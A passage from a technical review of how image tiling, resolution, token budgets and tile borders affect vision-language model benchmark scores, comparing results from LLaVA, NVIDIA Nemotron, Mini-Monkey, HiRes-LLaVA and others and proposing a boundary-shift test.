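| 4 × 4 | 3,645 | None | 49.4 | 58.1 | 26.0 | 31.0 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,645 | 1,536 | 47.9 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 26.0 |
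| 6 × 6 | 3,645 | None | 50.1 | 56.7 | 27.1 | 32.2 |
| 6 × 6 | 3,645 | 2,304 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 26.6 |
| 6 × 6 | 7,290 | None | 55.8 | 62.7 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 6 × 6 | 7,290 | 2,304 | 52.3 | 62.2 | 26.6 | 34.1 |

Enlargement lowered ChartQA scores in all three pairs, and it lowered scores on VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, by five points or more in two of them. DocVQA scores rose in two pairs and fell in one. Without enlargement, for example, a square image 700 pixels wide fits a 2 × 2 grid, and each view keeps all 729 tokens. Enlarged to 2,304 pixels, it fills a 6 × 6 grid, and under the lower cap each view keeps about 98 tokens. The total is the same, but there are 32 more tiles, and each remaining token is an average of several. Under the higher cap, enlargement would double the same image's token count from 3,645 to 7,290, and ChartQA scores still fell by 3.5 points.

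*Loud and Clear* (2026) found that enlargement can help models answer questions from images of retrieved document pages. It separates source detail from token count by resizing each page twice. The first resize sets the amount of detail, and the second resizes the result to give the desired number of tokens. A page that is shrunk and then enlarged has only the detail of the small copy but as many tokens as a sharp page of the same final size.

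This study fills in the combinations VILA left out. Accuracy improved with more detail at a fixed token count and with more tokens at a fixed level of detail. For two sizes of intermediate image, labelled 1K and 4K, accuracy rose with every increase in tokens. The researchers conclude that a larger token budget helps a model use evidence already in the image.

The second resize lengthens the sequence, but it also spreads each letter over more patches and widens the range of the position codes. Results from the same paper suggest that length alone isn't enough. The researchers tried other ways of adding tokens, including repetition and cutting the page into four tiles with no full-page view. Neither worked as well as enlarging the full page from its original file, which adds detail along with tokens.

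Enlarging the images may have failed to help LLaVA because its software cut them into as many as 36 tiles and then interpolated the output. In the two-resize test, *Loud and Clear* kept each page whole and let the token count grow.

### Tiling and native resolution at the same image size

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (November 2025) provides the closest recent control for tiling itself. It compares three versions, the third of which resizes each image as the tiling procedure would but does not split it into tiles.

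| Benchmark | Tiles | Native size | Undivided, resized as for tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 89.8 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| DocVQA | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| InfoVQA | 80.2 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| TextVQA | 85.6 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| OCRBench | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| OCRBench-V2, English | 61.4 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| OCRBench-V2, Chinese | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

On OCRBench, the undivided image scored 1.7 points below the tiled version at its native size but 0.8 points above it after resizing. Tiling's advantage apparently came from enlarging small images rather than from cutting them up. However, resizing lowered scores on InfoVQA and the Chinese part of OCRBench-V2.

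The 3.8-point gap on the English part of OCRBench-V2 is harder to interpret because the versions still differ in more than tiling. The paper gives no token counts for them, but its settings allow an estimate. Each 512-pixel tile has 1,024 patches, which the model reduces to 256 tokens, and the tiled version adds a thumbnail. The undivided versions also reduce the number of tokens by a factor of four. If they have no thumbnail, an image that fills n tiles gives

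$$V_{\text{tiles}} = 256(n+1), \qquad V_{\text{undivided}} = 256n.$$

The tiled version has 8% more tokens than the undivided versions with twelve tiles, and 50% more with two. It also reduces tokens by pixel shuffle (the operation InternVL calls pixel unshuffle), while the undivided versions use a convolution. In LLaVA's experiments, a change of that kind moved scores by more than the gap between the tiled and undivided versions. Tiling doesn't always help with reading text, since the undivided versions did better on the Chinese part of the same benchmark.

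For each version, NVIDIA's team tested the last ten checkpoints and reported the one with the highest average. Choosing the best of ten raises the reported average above the typical one, by about 1.5 standard deviations if the checkpoints vary independently. This applies to all three versions, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them. But the reported averages differ by only 0.3 points, and we can't tell whether that is more than noise without knowing how much the averages vary across checkpoints.

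### What each way of matching the token count changes

Every method of holding the token count steady has side effects, which the experimenter has to control for or at least report.

| Method | How it reduces the count | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling or interpolation | Averages neighbouring vectors | Blurs differences between neighbours; results depend on whether it comes before or after the connector |
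| Pixel shuffle or joining vectors | Places neighbouring vectors end to end | Loses nothing at first, but the connector takes wider input and needs more parameters |
| Extra convolutional stage | Combines neighbours with trained layers | Makes the encoder deeper and requires more training |
| Learned queries | Each query draws on the whole image | Adds trainable layers; tokens no longer belong to fixed places |
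| Pruning | Discards some tokens | Leaves parts of the image without a token |
| Merging by similarity | Combines vectors that resemble each other | One token may stand for several separate places |
| Region pooling | Combines neighbouring patches of similar appearance | Tokens cover areas of different sizes; small text may disappear into its surroundings |
| Larger patches | Divides the image more coarsely | Requires a new first layer; the encoder also has fewer patches to process |

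Enlarging the patches along with the image changes the least later in the model. A 672-pixel image with 28-pixel patches gives the same 24 × 24 grid as a 336-pixel image with 14-pixel patches, so the encoder's computation, the position table and the language model's sequence all stay the same. But each patch now contains 2,352 numbers instead of 588, and CLIP-L projects them to a vector of 1,024, so the encoder loses information before its first attention layer. The pretrained projection also no longer fits the larger patches, so differences between a model with 14-pixel patches and one with 28-pixel patches could come from retraining as well as from resolution.

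Region pooling, the newest method in the table, produces tokens for regions instead of patches. *T-REN* (2026) uses it in an image encoder whose token count stays nearly constant as resolution rises, and its results on vision tasks generally improve with resolution. *Differentiable Hierarchical Visual Tokenization* (2025) applies a related idea to image classification. It compared models across image sizes from 64 to 768 pixels, adding a merging step that gave every model a similar number of tokens, and its adaptive method handled large images better than the alternatives. Neither result comes from a model that answers questions in text.

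In *RVLM*, Khosla, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models with the same architecture, data and procedure, one with patch tokens and one with tokens pooled from image regions. Across 35 tasks, the region model averaged 83.4 with 773 tokens per image, and the patch model 82.8 with 985. They then tested both models on 21,273 images of 2.08 to 2.63 megapixels, under seven limits on image size. At comparable token counts, the region model scored higher throughout, which they attribute to its capacity for more pixels per token. But the models also differ in how they pool, so the advantage isn't an effect of resolution alone. The region model did worse where the relevant detail is tiny. It scored 4.9 points lower than the patch model on InfoVQA and 3.3 points lower on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests locating small items on a screen.

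In the same study, the reduction method affected some results even when the token count was equal for every image. Khosla and colleagues shortened the patch model's sequences with a pruning method, a merging method and a mixture of the two, each set to leave as many tokens as the region model used for that image. All the methods performed about equally well on questions about images, but pruning and merging caused large drops on pointing, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on exact locations. Part of the gap may come from training, since the region model was trained on region tokens from the start, while the other methods shortened the sequences of a model trained on complete ones.

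## Objects split across tile boundaries

Comparing a tiled image with an undivided one also tests the effect of a tile border running through the object the question is about, which is unrelated to resolution. NVIDIA's comparison averages over every question in a benchmark, including those where no border touches the relevant object. If border crossings lower scores by ten points but affect only a fifth of the questions, the average falls by two points, and an unrelated advantage of tiling could easily offset that drop.

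### What a border does to an object

InternVL3 cuts the 1,344 × 896 photograph from the earlier example into three columns and two rows of 448-pixel tiles. If the 112-pixel object is centered on the border between the first two tiles of the top row, four patches of its eight-patch width fall in each tile.

When a tile boundary splits an object, the encoder processes the two halves separately, so each may resemble something else. In *Mini-Monkey*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of the word "breakdown", which a boundary can split into "break" and "down", two words with other meanings. They call such errors the semantic sawtooth effect.

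After merging, each half of the object is two tokens wide. InternVL3 lists its tokens tile by tile, with 16 tokens per row and 256 per tile. Horizontal neighbours are therefore one place apart in the sequence within a tile, but 241 places apart across the vertical border. For vertical neighbours, the distance grows from 16 places within a tile to 528 across the horizontal border. LLaVA-NeXT avoids these jumps because its rows of tokens span the whole canvas.

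The language model then has to match the two halves, even though the encoder reused the same position codes in both tiles. The thumbnail helps if the object is large enough. Here the object is 37 pixels wide in the thumbnail, or less than three patches, which may be enough to recognise a football but not to read a label.

How often a border crosses an object depends on the object's size. For a square object with sides of w pixels, placed at random in this photograph, the chance is

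$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{2w}{1344-w}\right)\left(1-\frac{w}{896-w}\right).$$

| Side of the object, in pixels | Chance that a border crosses it | Width in the thumbnail, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4% | 5 |
| 112 | 30% | 37 |
| 400 | 97% | 133 |

Tile borders cross most large objects, but these usually remain recognisable in the thumbnail. Borders rarely cross small objects, but when they do, the thumbnail is little help. A line of text has both problems, because it is long enough to meet a border and its letters are too small to read in the thumbnail.

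Changing the tile grid also moves the tile borders. A two-by-two grid cuts an object at the centre of the picture into four, while a three-by-three grid can leave it whole in the middle tile. If a model does better with the finer grid, the reason may be the additional detail or the new position of the borders. Single-pass encoding has no tile borders at any image size, so comparing it with tiling also changes whether objects can be split.

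### Tiles with and without a view of the whole

In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (December 2025), Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish reproduced the tiling scheme of Monkey, a 2023 model. They trained five versions of a LLaVA-style model with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The baseline shrinks the whole image to one view. The other four use two-by-two or three-by-three tiles, with or without a thumbnail.

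| Tiles | Thumbnail | ScienceQA | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.3 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 28.3 | 58.4 | 78.6 |
| 2 × 2 | No | 73.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 81.9 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 78.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 30.6 | 81.5 |
| 3 × 3 | No | 66.1 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| 3 × 3 | Yes | 80.2 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 77.0 |

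Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues conclude that tiling recovers fine detail and the thumbnail restores coherence, and their ScienceQA results fit this conclusion. They also write that tasks involving small text benefited most, but every tiled version scored below the baseline on TextVQA, the benchmark that tests reading.

With two-by-two tiles and no thumbnail, the TextVQA score fell by 13.2 points, and adding the thumbnail recovered 10.1 of them. We would expect this if borders had cut through words and the thumbnail showed them whole. But the thumbnail also adds a quarter more visual tokens, the same confound as in the LLaVA-1.5-HD test. The study doesn't separate questions about objects on a border from the rest, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the cuts.

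Fragmentation is an even less certain explanation for LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended answers. Every tiled version lost at least 27 points, and the thumbnail recovered only two of the 30 points lost with two-by-two tiles. LLaVA's developers, who also use tiles, reported scores above 70 on what appears to be the same benchmark. Tiling therefore doesn't have to cause such a large drop, and this model's training or the way it combines the views is a more likely cause. The POPE score of 33 for three-by-three tiles alone also looks like a broader failure. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would have an F1 score of about 67.

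*LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison of single-pass and tiled encoding, using the same architecture, training data and maximum image size (1,008 × 1,008 pixels) for both. The researchers note that cutting objects in natural images makes it hard to separate a model's ability to judge position from its ability to recognise things. They therefore built ShapeGrid for the position test, a set of synthetic images of geometric shapes laid out to line up with the tiles.

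A scheme that splits objects can still perform best overall. In the pilot study for *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), the best configuration used tiles, followed by a sixteenfold token reduction after the encoder. The team used this configuration as the baseline for its later experiments.

### Moving an object onto the border

A more direct test keeps the image size fixed and changes only the object's position. *HiRes-LLaVA* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this, EntityGrid-QA, which places words, numbers, shapes and everyday objects on a blank canvas two tiles wide and two tiles high. Objects can appear in nine positions, arranged three by three. The four corner positions each lie within a single tile, and the other five lie on a border between tiles. The models had to identify objects, count them or say where they were.

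The benchmark's main measure divides the average accuracy at the five border positions by the average at the four corners:

$$D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{border}} A_p}{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{corner}} A_p}.$$

A value below one means the model does worse when an object lies on a tile border. In a demonstration with a picture of a bear, three existing models were typically less accurate when the bear straddled tiles, while HiRes-LLaVA's accuracy stayed about the same across all nine positions. Image size and grid were fixed, so differences in source detail or token count can't explain the drop.

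The border positions are also nearer the centre of the picture than the corners, and the measure doesn't correct for this. The bias probably works against the finding, though, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and a model trained on photographs should, if anything, do better there.

*LLaVA-UHD* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model whose internal workings are not public. The researchers showed it pictures of four circles in different positions and asked 15 times per picture how many circles there were. They also varied the colours and shapes. The average answer depended on the circles' position, in a pattern of 256-pixel squares. It was highest in the central square, lower along the middle of each side and closest to four in the corners.

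When shown four circles, GPT-4V answered four 66.1% of the time, five 16.6%, three 10.2%, eight 5.2% and sixteen 1.9%. OpenAI's documentation says GPT-4V cuts large images into 512-pixel tiles. Xu and colleagues suspect that the tiles overlap when an image's dimensions aren't multiples of 512, so that GPT-4V counts a circle twice if it lies in the overlap of two tiles and four times if it lies in the overlap of four. This would explain the answers of eight and sixteen as duplication rather than the loss of part of an object. It would account for only about a fifth of the wrong answers, since most were off by one.

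A second experiment may show what happens when tile borders cut through objects. Xu and colleagues resized a picture of circles in small steps and asked GPT-4V to count the circles 30 times at each size. Most answers were correct when the picture fit in one tile. At larger sizes, twelve became the most common answer, possibly because the model counted the parts of divided circles separately. At still larger sizes, the answers varied among nine, twelve and sixteen. Resizing changes the scale and token count as well as the position of the borders, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain many of the results.

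### Overlapping crops and second grids

The simplest remedy is to overlap neighbouring tiles, so that an object on the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. Using InternVL2-2B, Huang, Liu and colleagues compared this with their own remedy, which cuts the image a second time along different lines.

| Tiles | Fine-tuned | TextVQA | OCRBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 73.4 | 784 | 85.2 |
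| Standard, 32 tiles | No | 74.3 | 782 | 85.9 |
| Overlapping | No | 70.6 | 758 | 83.5 |
| Standard | Yes | 73.3 | 787 | 85.3 |
| Second grid added | No | 75.2 | 800 | 86.7 |
| Second grid added | Yes | 76.0 | 806 | 88.0 |

(The paper doesn't say whether the overlapping and 32-tile versions had extra training, but it lists them under the unmodified baseline.)

Overlapping tiles lowered all three scores. Huang, Liu and colleagues blame the duplicated content, which they say may lead the model to describe things that aren't there. This is consistent with the double counting suspected in GPT-4V. But a model trained on tiles that never overlap has not been trained to recognise duplicates, so the result may not hold for one trained with overlap from the start.

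Molmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and MolmoAct, a related model for controlling robots, encode overlapping tiles but drop the duplicate features before they reach the language model. For example, two tiles, each 24 patches wide, might share a strip of eight patches, with each tile dropping its outer four after encoding. An object eight patches wide and centred on the join would appear whole in both tiles, so the encoder would process its two halves together, and the language model would still receive only one copy.

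Overlap reduces the area the tiles can cover. Two tiles now span 40 patches instead of 48, so a two-by-two grid covers 1,600 distinct patches instead of 2,304, a loss of 31%. Adding overlap without adding tiles therefore also reduces the canvas and the token count. Keeping the canvas the same size requires more tiles and more encoder computation. Objects wider than the shared strip can still lose part of their context.

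The second-grid method sends the language model three versions of the picture: one divided into a fine grid of 10 to 24 tiles, one divided into a coarser grid of three to eight, and a thumbnail. The coarse grid's borders are meant to fall in different places from the fine grid's, so an object split in one version should be whole in the other. The software therefore rejects any coarse grid whose number of rows or columns divides evenly into that of the fine grid. Some borders can still coincide, because two grids share a line whenever their row or column counts have a common factor greater than one. For example, a six-by-three grid and a four-by-two grid both cut the picture in half along its longer side. The published rule allows this pair, and both grids fit a picture twice as long as it is wide.

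The extra grid also lengthens the sequence and shows each object at another scale. To test whether more tiles alone would help, Huang, Liu and colleagues gave the baseline up to 48 tiles. Its TextVQA score stayed between 74.0 and 74.4, and its OCRBench score fell to 767 at 48 tiles. They compared these results with the fine-tuned version of their method, which makes the difference look larger. Without fine-tuning, adding the second grid still beat the baseline with 32 tiles by 0.9 points on TextVQA and 18 on OCRBench. That gain can't come from the number of tiles, but it could come from the second scale. A control with two grids whose borders coincide would help to separate the effect of scale from the effect of splitting fewer objects.

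Huang, Liu and colleagues also argue that borders harm small models more than large ones. They show a question that the 2-billion-parameter InternVL2 gets wrong after a border cuts the relevant words, while the 26-billion-parameter version answers correctly. Their benchmark scores don't show this pattern. Adding the second grid raised the TextVQA score by 1.8 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.6 at 2 billion and 1.9 at 8 billion.

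Fragmentation also affects systems that search a large image for the part that matters. In *MRD*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied RAP, which cuts the image into small crops, scores each against the question and gives the model the best matches. If the crops divide an object, some of its parts may score poorly and never reach the model. They classified by hand the causes of RAP's failures on V* Bench, a test of finding small details. Fragmentation played a part in 8.9% of all questions according to the paper's table, but 10.7% according to its text. The table and text swap the figures for fragmentation and distracting backgrounds.

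Their remedy scores the image with larger crops as well. If a small crop has score s and the larger crop containing it has score S, the combined score is

$$s_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{s\,S}.$$

A fragment can benefit from a larger crop that contains the whole object. In the table, adding larger crops cut fragmentation errors from 8.9% to 5.3% of questions and raised overall accuracy from 83.6% to 85.8%. But each larger crop is made up of whole smaller crops, so an object that crosses a larger crop's border is still split at both scales. These errors also concern which parts of the image reach the model at all, so their frequency isn't an estimate of how often encoder tiles cause mistakes.

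### Sharing information between tiles

Another approach keeps the tile borders but lets information cross them. Every patch could attend to every patch in the other tiles, but this would remove most of the computational advantage of tiling.

HiRes-LLaVA uses a method that takes less computation. It adds a module at four late layers of the encoder (19 to 22) that reassembles the tiles' features into one map of the whole picture. A small convolution mixes each position with its immediate neighbours, including those across a tile border. The module also shrinks the map, applies attention to the smaller version and enlarges the result. It then adds the outputs of the convolution and the attention to the original features and divides the map into tiles again.

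The method adds trainable layers to an otherwise frozen encoder, though it doesn't add visual tokens or source detail, so a gain on an ordinary benchmark could come from the extra capacity. The nine-position test is better evidence because extra capacity alone should also help in the corners, whereas repairing the borders should help mainly at the border positions.

*INF-LLaVA* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cuts a 1,008 × 1,008 image into nine ordinary tiles of 336 × 336 pixels. It then makes nine more crops by taking every third pixel in each direction, starting from a different pixel each time. Each of these strided crops shows the whole picture at a third of its width and height, so no tile border splits an object, and together the nine contain every original pixel. Attention between matching parts of the two sets combines their features, and average pooling reduces the result to the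 number of tokens from a single tile.

| Crops | POPE | SEEDBench | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tiles | 86.1 | 66.6 | 27.8 | 56.3 |
| Strided crops | 86.2 | 70.1 | 32.4 | 62.9 |
| Both, features added | 85.8 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 60.1 |
| Both, with attention between them | 87.0 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 66.4 |

Strided crops did better than ordinary tiles on three of the four benchmarks and about equally well on POPE. Ma and colleagues suggest that the tiles had cut through objects. Both versions start from the same pixels, and all these experiments apparently included a thumbnail, so the lack of an overview doesn't explain the tiles' lower scores. But each strided crop also gives the encoder the context of the whole scene and shows every object at a third of the scale. Any of these differences could have helped. The figures also need some caution, because another table in the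 paper lists the full model at 34.5 on MM-Vet and 67.5 on LLaVA-Bench.

Spatial markers, such as the separators tested for MM1.5, are the least invasive remedy. LLaVA-UHD uses commas and line breaks as markers. Removing them lowered VQAv2 from 81.2 to 79.3 and TextVQA from 66.1 to 65.4, compared with the version that uses nearly the same amount of compute. The effects in MM1.5 were smaller and less consistent. Markers can help the language model match two halves of an object, but they can't restore the information the encoder would have exchanged between those halves.

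### A boundary-shift test

The most direct way to measure the cost of a cut is to slide the picture under a fixed grid. Place a picture 1,008 pixels wide and 896 high on a plain canvas of 1,344 × 896, which gives InternVL3 its usual three-by-two grid. Choose a question about an object 168 pixels wide whose left edge is 196 pixels from the left edge of the picture, and make sure it doesn't touch the horizontal border. Then test three positions:

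| Picture moved right by | Object's horizontal extent on the canvas | Position relative to the border at 448 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 196 to 364 | Whole, in the first tile |
| 168 pixels | 364 to 532 | Cut in half |
| 336 pixels | 532 to 700 | Whole, in the second tile |

The canvas, scale, source detail and number of visual tokens are the same in all three. Each shift is 168 pixels, a multiple of 28, so the object lines up with the grid of patches and merged tokens in the same way each time. The alignment also stays the same in the thumbnail, where each shift is 56 pixels, another multiple of 28. A shift of 100 pixels would change how the patches divide the object and introduce a new confound.

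If A is the accuracy at each position, the effect of the cut is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{cut}} - \frac{A_{\text{first tile}} + A_{\text{second tile}}}{2}.$$

Averaging the two outer positions cancels any steady change in accuracy from left to right. The test should also run the same three canvases through a single-pass model such as Qwen2.5-VL, which has no tile border at 448 pixels. Its Δ measures the effect of position alone, so subtracting it from the tiled model's Δ gives a better estimate of the border's effect. Repeating the test without the thumbnail would show how much of the lost accuracy the thumbnail recovers, although a model trained with a thumbnail might do worse without it for other reasons.

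EntityGrid-QA already does much of this test by moving objects on and off the borders of a fixed grid, but it uses isolated objects on a blank canvas and does not correct its measure for position. Xu and colleagues moved shapes in the same way but had to infer GPT-4V's grid from its answers. Neither experiment shifts a natural image under a known grid and subtracts the result for a single-pass model.

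## Changing resolution at inference compared with retraining at that resolution

The boundary-shift test runs altered pictures through an already trained model. Many studies of resolution do the same, because running one released model at ten image sizes takes far less compute than training ten models. These studies measure how a trained model handles a different input, but a developer choosing an input size usually wants to know how good a model would be after training at that size.

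Let S(a, b) be the score of a model trained at setting a and run at setting b. The gain from retraining then has two parts:

$$S(b,b)-S(a,a)=\underbrace{\big[S(a,b)-S(a,a)\big]}_{\text{new input, same model}}+\underbrace{\big[S(b,b)-S(a,b)\big]}_{\text{adaptation}}$$

Raising the resolution only at inference may make a model perform worse, even when training at that resolution would have improved it.

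### Image classifiers trained at one size and tested at another

Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers, which assign one label to each photograph. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) traced part of it to cropping. During training, standard software crops a random region of each photograph and resizes it to a square of, for example, 224 × 224 pixels. During testing, it takes one large crop from the middle. The random regions are usually smaller than the central crop, so the same object fills more of the square in training. With the usual settings, objects in test images appear on average at about 80% of their training size.

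Enlarging the test image by a factor of 1/0.80 = 1.25 restores the match, which for a network trained at 224 pixels means testing at about 280. The researchers checked this with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. Of the sizes they tried, 288 pixels gave the highest accuracy:

| Test size, pixels | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
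| Accuracy, % | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Accuracy fell beyond 288 pixels partly because a larger input changes the values that reach the classifier. ResNet-50 averages its last grid of features before choosing a label. That grid is 7 × 7 at 224 pixels and 14 × 14 at 448. Averages over more positions vary less, so the classifier receives values distributed differently from those it was trained on. Touvron and colleagues retrained only the classifier and the normalisation layer before the averaging step, using images at the test size. This raised the best accuracy to 79.0% and moved the best test size from 288 to 384 pixels.

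Without adaptation, the network scored 0.7 points lower at 384 pixels than at 288. After adaptation, it did best at 384, so the earlier drop was not evidence that the extra pixels were useless. The adapted network also beat one trained at 384 pixels from the start, and took 151.5 hours to train instead of 348.5. Object size may not explain the whole gain. Most ImageNet photographs are larger than 224 pixels, so a larger test image also keeps more of their detail.

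In a follow-up paper, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied the correction to EfficientNet, a newer family of classifiers. Their largest model reached 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time.

### Running LLaVA above and below its training setting

LLaVA's developers ran three versions of their smallest model at settings other than those used in training. The table rearranges their DocVQA scores so that each column shows one trained model. Each setting is a combination of the largest permitted grid and the token cap, and bold marks the score at the model's training setting.

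| Setting at inference | Trained at 2 × 2, 3,645 tokens | Trained at 4 × 4, 3,645 tokens | Trained at 6 × 6, 7,290 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view, 729 tokens | 37.3 | – | – |
| 1 × 1 and thumbnail, 1,458 tokens | 44.9 | 43.9 | 44.3 |
| 2 × 2, 3,645 tokens | **58.8** | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| 4 × 4, 3,645 tokens | 53.4 | **58.1** | 58.1 |
| 4 × 4, 7,290 tokens | 51.4 | 55.8 | – |
| 6 × 6, 3,645 tokens | – | – | 55.8 |
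| 6 × 6, 7,290 tokens | – | 55.5 | **62.7** |

The heading of the middle column corrects what looks like an error in the original post, which labels this model "(16+1)*729", a cap of 12,393 tokens. At 4 × 4 and 3,645 tokens, its scores on all nine benchmarks are identical to those of the model trained with a cap of 3,645. Elsewhere the post lists a separate run with the higher cap, which scored 61.2 on DocVQA. With the corrected label, 7,290 tokens is twice the maximum the model was trained on. With the original label, the model would appear to get worse when its allowance rises from 3,645 to 7,290 tokens, even though that is well within its training range.

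When the first model's largest grid grows from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 at inference and the cap stays at 3,645 tokens, its DocVQA score drops by 5.4 points. A model trained at the new setting scores 4.7 points higher than that, so moving both training and inference to the larger grid lowers the score by 0.7 points. Someone who ran only the first model would overestimate the loss from the larger grid almost eightfold.

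Doubling the cap to 7,290 tokens, enough for ten views, lowers the first model's score further, to 51.4. Its ChartQA score also falls, from 49.2 to 45.2 and then to 41.1. Its InfoVQA score rises from 25.7 to 26.5, then drops to 25.4.

A model trained at 2 × 2 has never received a grid of 16 tiles. It has also never received interpolated tokens, because a full 2 × 2 grid with its thumbnail gives exactly 3,645 tokens and needs no reduction. Interpolation is an unlikely cause of the second drop, because the higher cap leaves about 429 tokens per view in a full 16-tile grid instead of 214, so the software interpolates less. The longer sequence is a more likely cause.

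When run at three settings below its training setting, the model trained at 6 × 6 scored within a point of models trained at those settings. At 2 × 2, it scored 59.0, against 58.8 for the model trained there. At 4 × 4 with 3,645 tokens, it and the model trained at that setting both scored 58.1. At 6 × 6 with the cap lowered to 3,645 tokens, it scored 55.8, against 56.7 for a model trained with that cap.

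A likely reason for this asymmetry is that the grid and cap are upper limits. A model trained with a limit of 6 × 6 has also processed many smaller images on small grids, whereas a model trained with a limit of 2 × 2 has never processed more than four tiles at once. Training at 6 × 6 did not noticeably improve performance on 2 × 2 inputs, and the model's advantage of nearly four points appeared only on the larger input. Each column comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

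### A second view with almost no new pixels

The resolution hardly changes between the first two rows of the table. In the first, the model receives a single view of the page at 384 × 384 pixels. In the second, it receives a 1 × 1 grid, which is one tile covering the whole page, and a thumbnail of the same size. The tile and thumbnail may differ a little if the software pads one and stretches the other, but neither contains much more detail than the single view. The DocVQA score nevertheless rose from 37.3 to 44.9 and ChartQA from 29.0 to 33.3. POPE rose by 1.3 points, while ScienceQA fell by one point.

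One explanation is that the language model has twice as many image tokens to use and processes the second copy of the page with access to the first. The other is that a thumbnail with one tile is close to the training format, since this model received each image in training as a thumbnail with tiles and never as a lone view.

Replacing the second copy with a blank tile would preserve the token count and format. If the score stayed near 44.9, the gain would not depend on the second copy's content. Separating token count from familiarity requires training two models, one on single views and one on doubled views, and testing each in the format it was trained on. If familiarity explains the gain, the two should score about the same.

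Going from the single view to a 2 × 2 grid raised the DocVQA score by 21.5 points, but 7.6 of them, more than a third, appeared before the resolution increased. Whatever caused this early gain, sharper images do not account for the whole difference between one view and several tiles.

### Partial retraining and extra tiles

A middle option between leaving a model unchanged and retraining it from scratch is to adapt some of its weights, as with ResNet-50. Idefics2 uses an encoder adapted this way, which had originally learned from small square images. Its position vectors were interpolated so that it could take larger images in their original proportions, and it was then trained with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and learns small matrices to add to them. The adapted encoder performed about as well as one given square images, and smaller images no longer needed as much computation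 as large ones. Because the position vectors and the weights changed together, a comparison with the original encoder measures the effect of the whole adaptation. Raising the resolution only at evaluation, as in the Idefics2 five-view test, barely changed the scores.

MM1.5 reports that using more tiles at inference than in training works, but that training with the larger number works better. Lowering the minimum grid size from four tiles to one at inference alone hurt tasks that involve image coordinates, because the model had learned to convert positions within tiles to positions in the whole image. Changing resolution can therefore affect a skill that has little to do with fine detail.

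### The Separable Law across 26 models

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, tested 26 released models without retraining any of them. The models come from three InternVL series and two Qwen series, and their language models have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers resized every image so that its longer side measured 224, 336, 512, 768, 1,024 or 2,048 pixels. They used four benchmarks built from high-resolution images: HR-Bench, MME-RealWorld, TreeBench and V* Bench. They also tested HR-Bench at 4,096 pixels. The 25 combinations of benchmark and image size gave 650 measurements across the 26 models, based on about 537,000 answers.

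For each model series on each benchmark, Zhao and colleagues fitted the formula

$$L(N,R)=e_\infty+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{R^\beta},$$

where L is the share of wrong answers, N the number of parameters in the language model and R the number of visual tokens. The floor e∞ is the error that would remain if both N and R grew without limit. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the other two terms shrink. The researchers call the formula the Separable Law because N and R appear in separate terms, so more tokens remove the same amount of error whatever the size of the language model.

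The 20 fits together account for about 90% of the variation in error. A version of the formula that multiplies the two terms, as an earlier scaling law did, had 53% more squared error than the original. Adding a term that combines N and R reduced squared error by only 3%, too little to justify 21 more parameters by the researchers' criterion.

The two families have very different exponents. The last two columns of the table convert the median exponents into the effect of a doubling.

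| Family | Median α | Median β | Cut in the N term when N doubles | Cut in the R term when R doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.19 | 4.66 | 12% | 96% |
| Qwen | 0.59 | 0.17 | 34% | 11% |

These medians exclude fits in which an exponent reached the search limit of 10. This happened for β in nine of the twelve InternVL fits, so the true median for that family would be higher still. It happened for α in three of the eight Qwen fits, and including them raises the median to 0.78.

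In the InternVL groups, the largest average visual token count was 1.07 to 1.55 times the smallest, compared with 34 to 360 times in the Qwen groups. Taken literally, the table implies that doubling InternVL's visual tokens would almost eliminate one source of error, but no InternVL group's average count varied that much.

InternVL's range is narrow because an image's grid depends largely on its proportions, and the study allowed at most 12 tiles. A 4:3 image gets a grid of four by three tiles at both 224 × 168 and 2,048 × 1,536 pixels, which comes to 3,328 tokens with the thumbnail. The software enlarges the smaller version eightfold in each direction to fill 1,792 × 1,344 pixels. For 69.9% of the 3,166 questions checked with InternVL3.5-8B, the tile count was the same at all six sizes.

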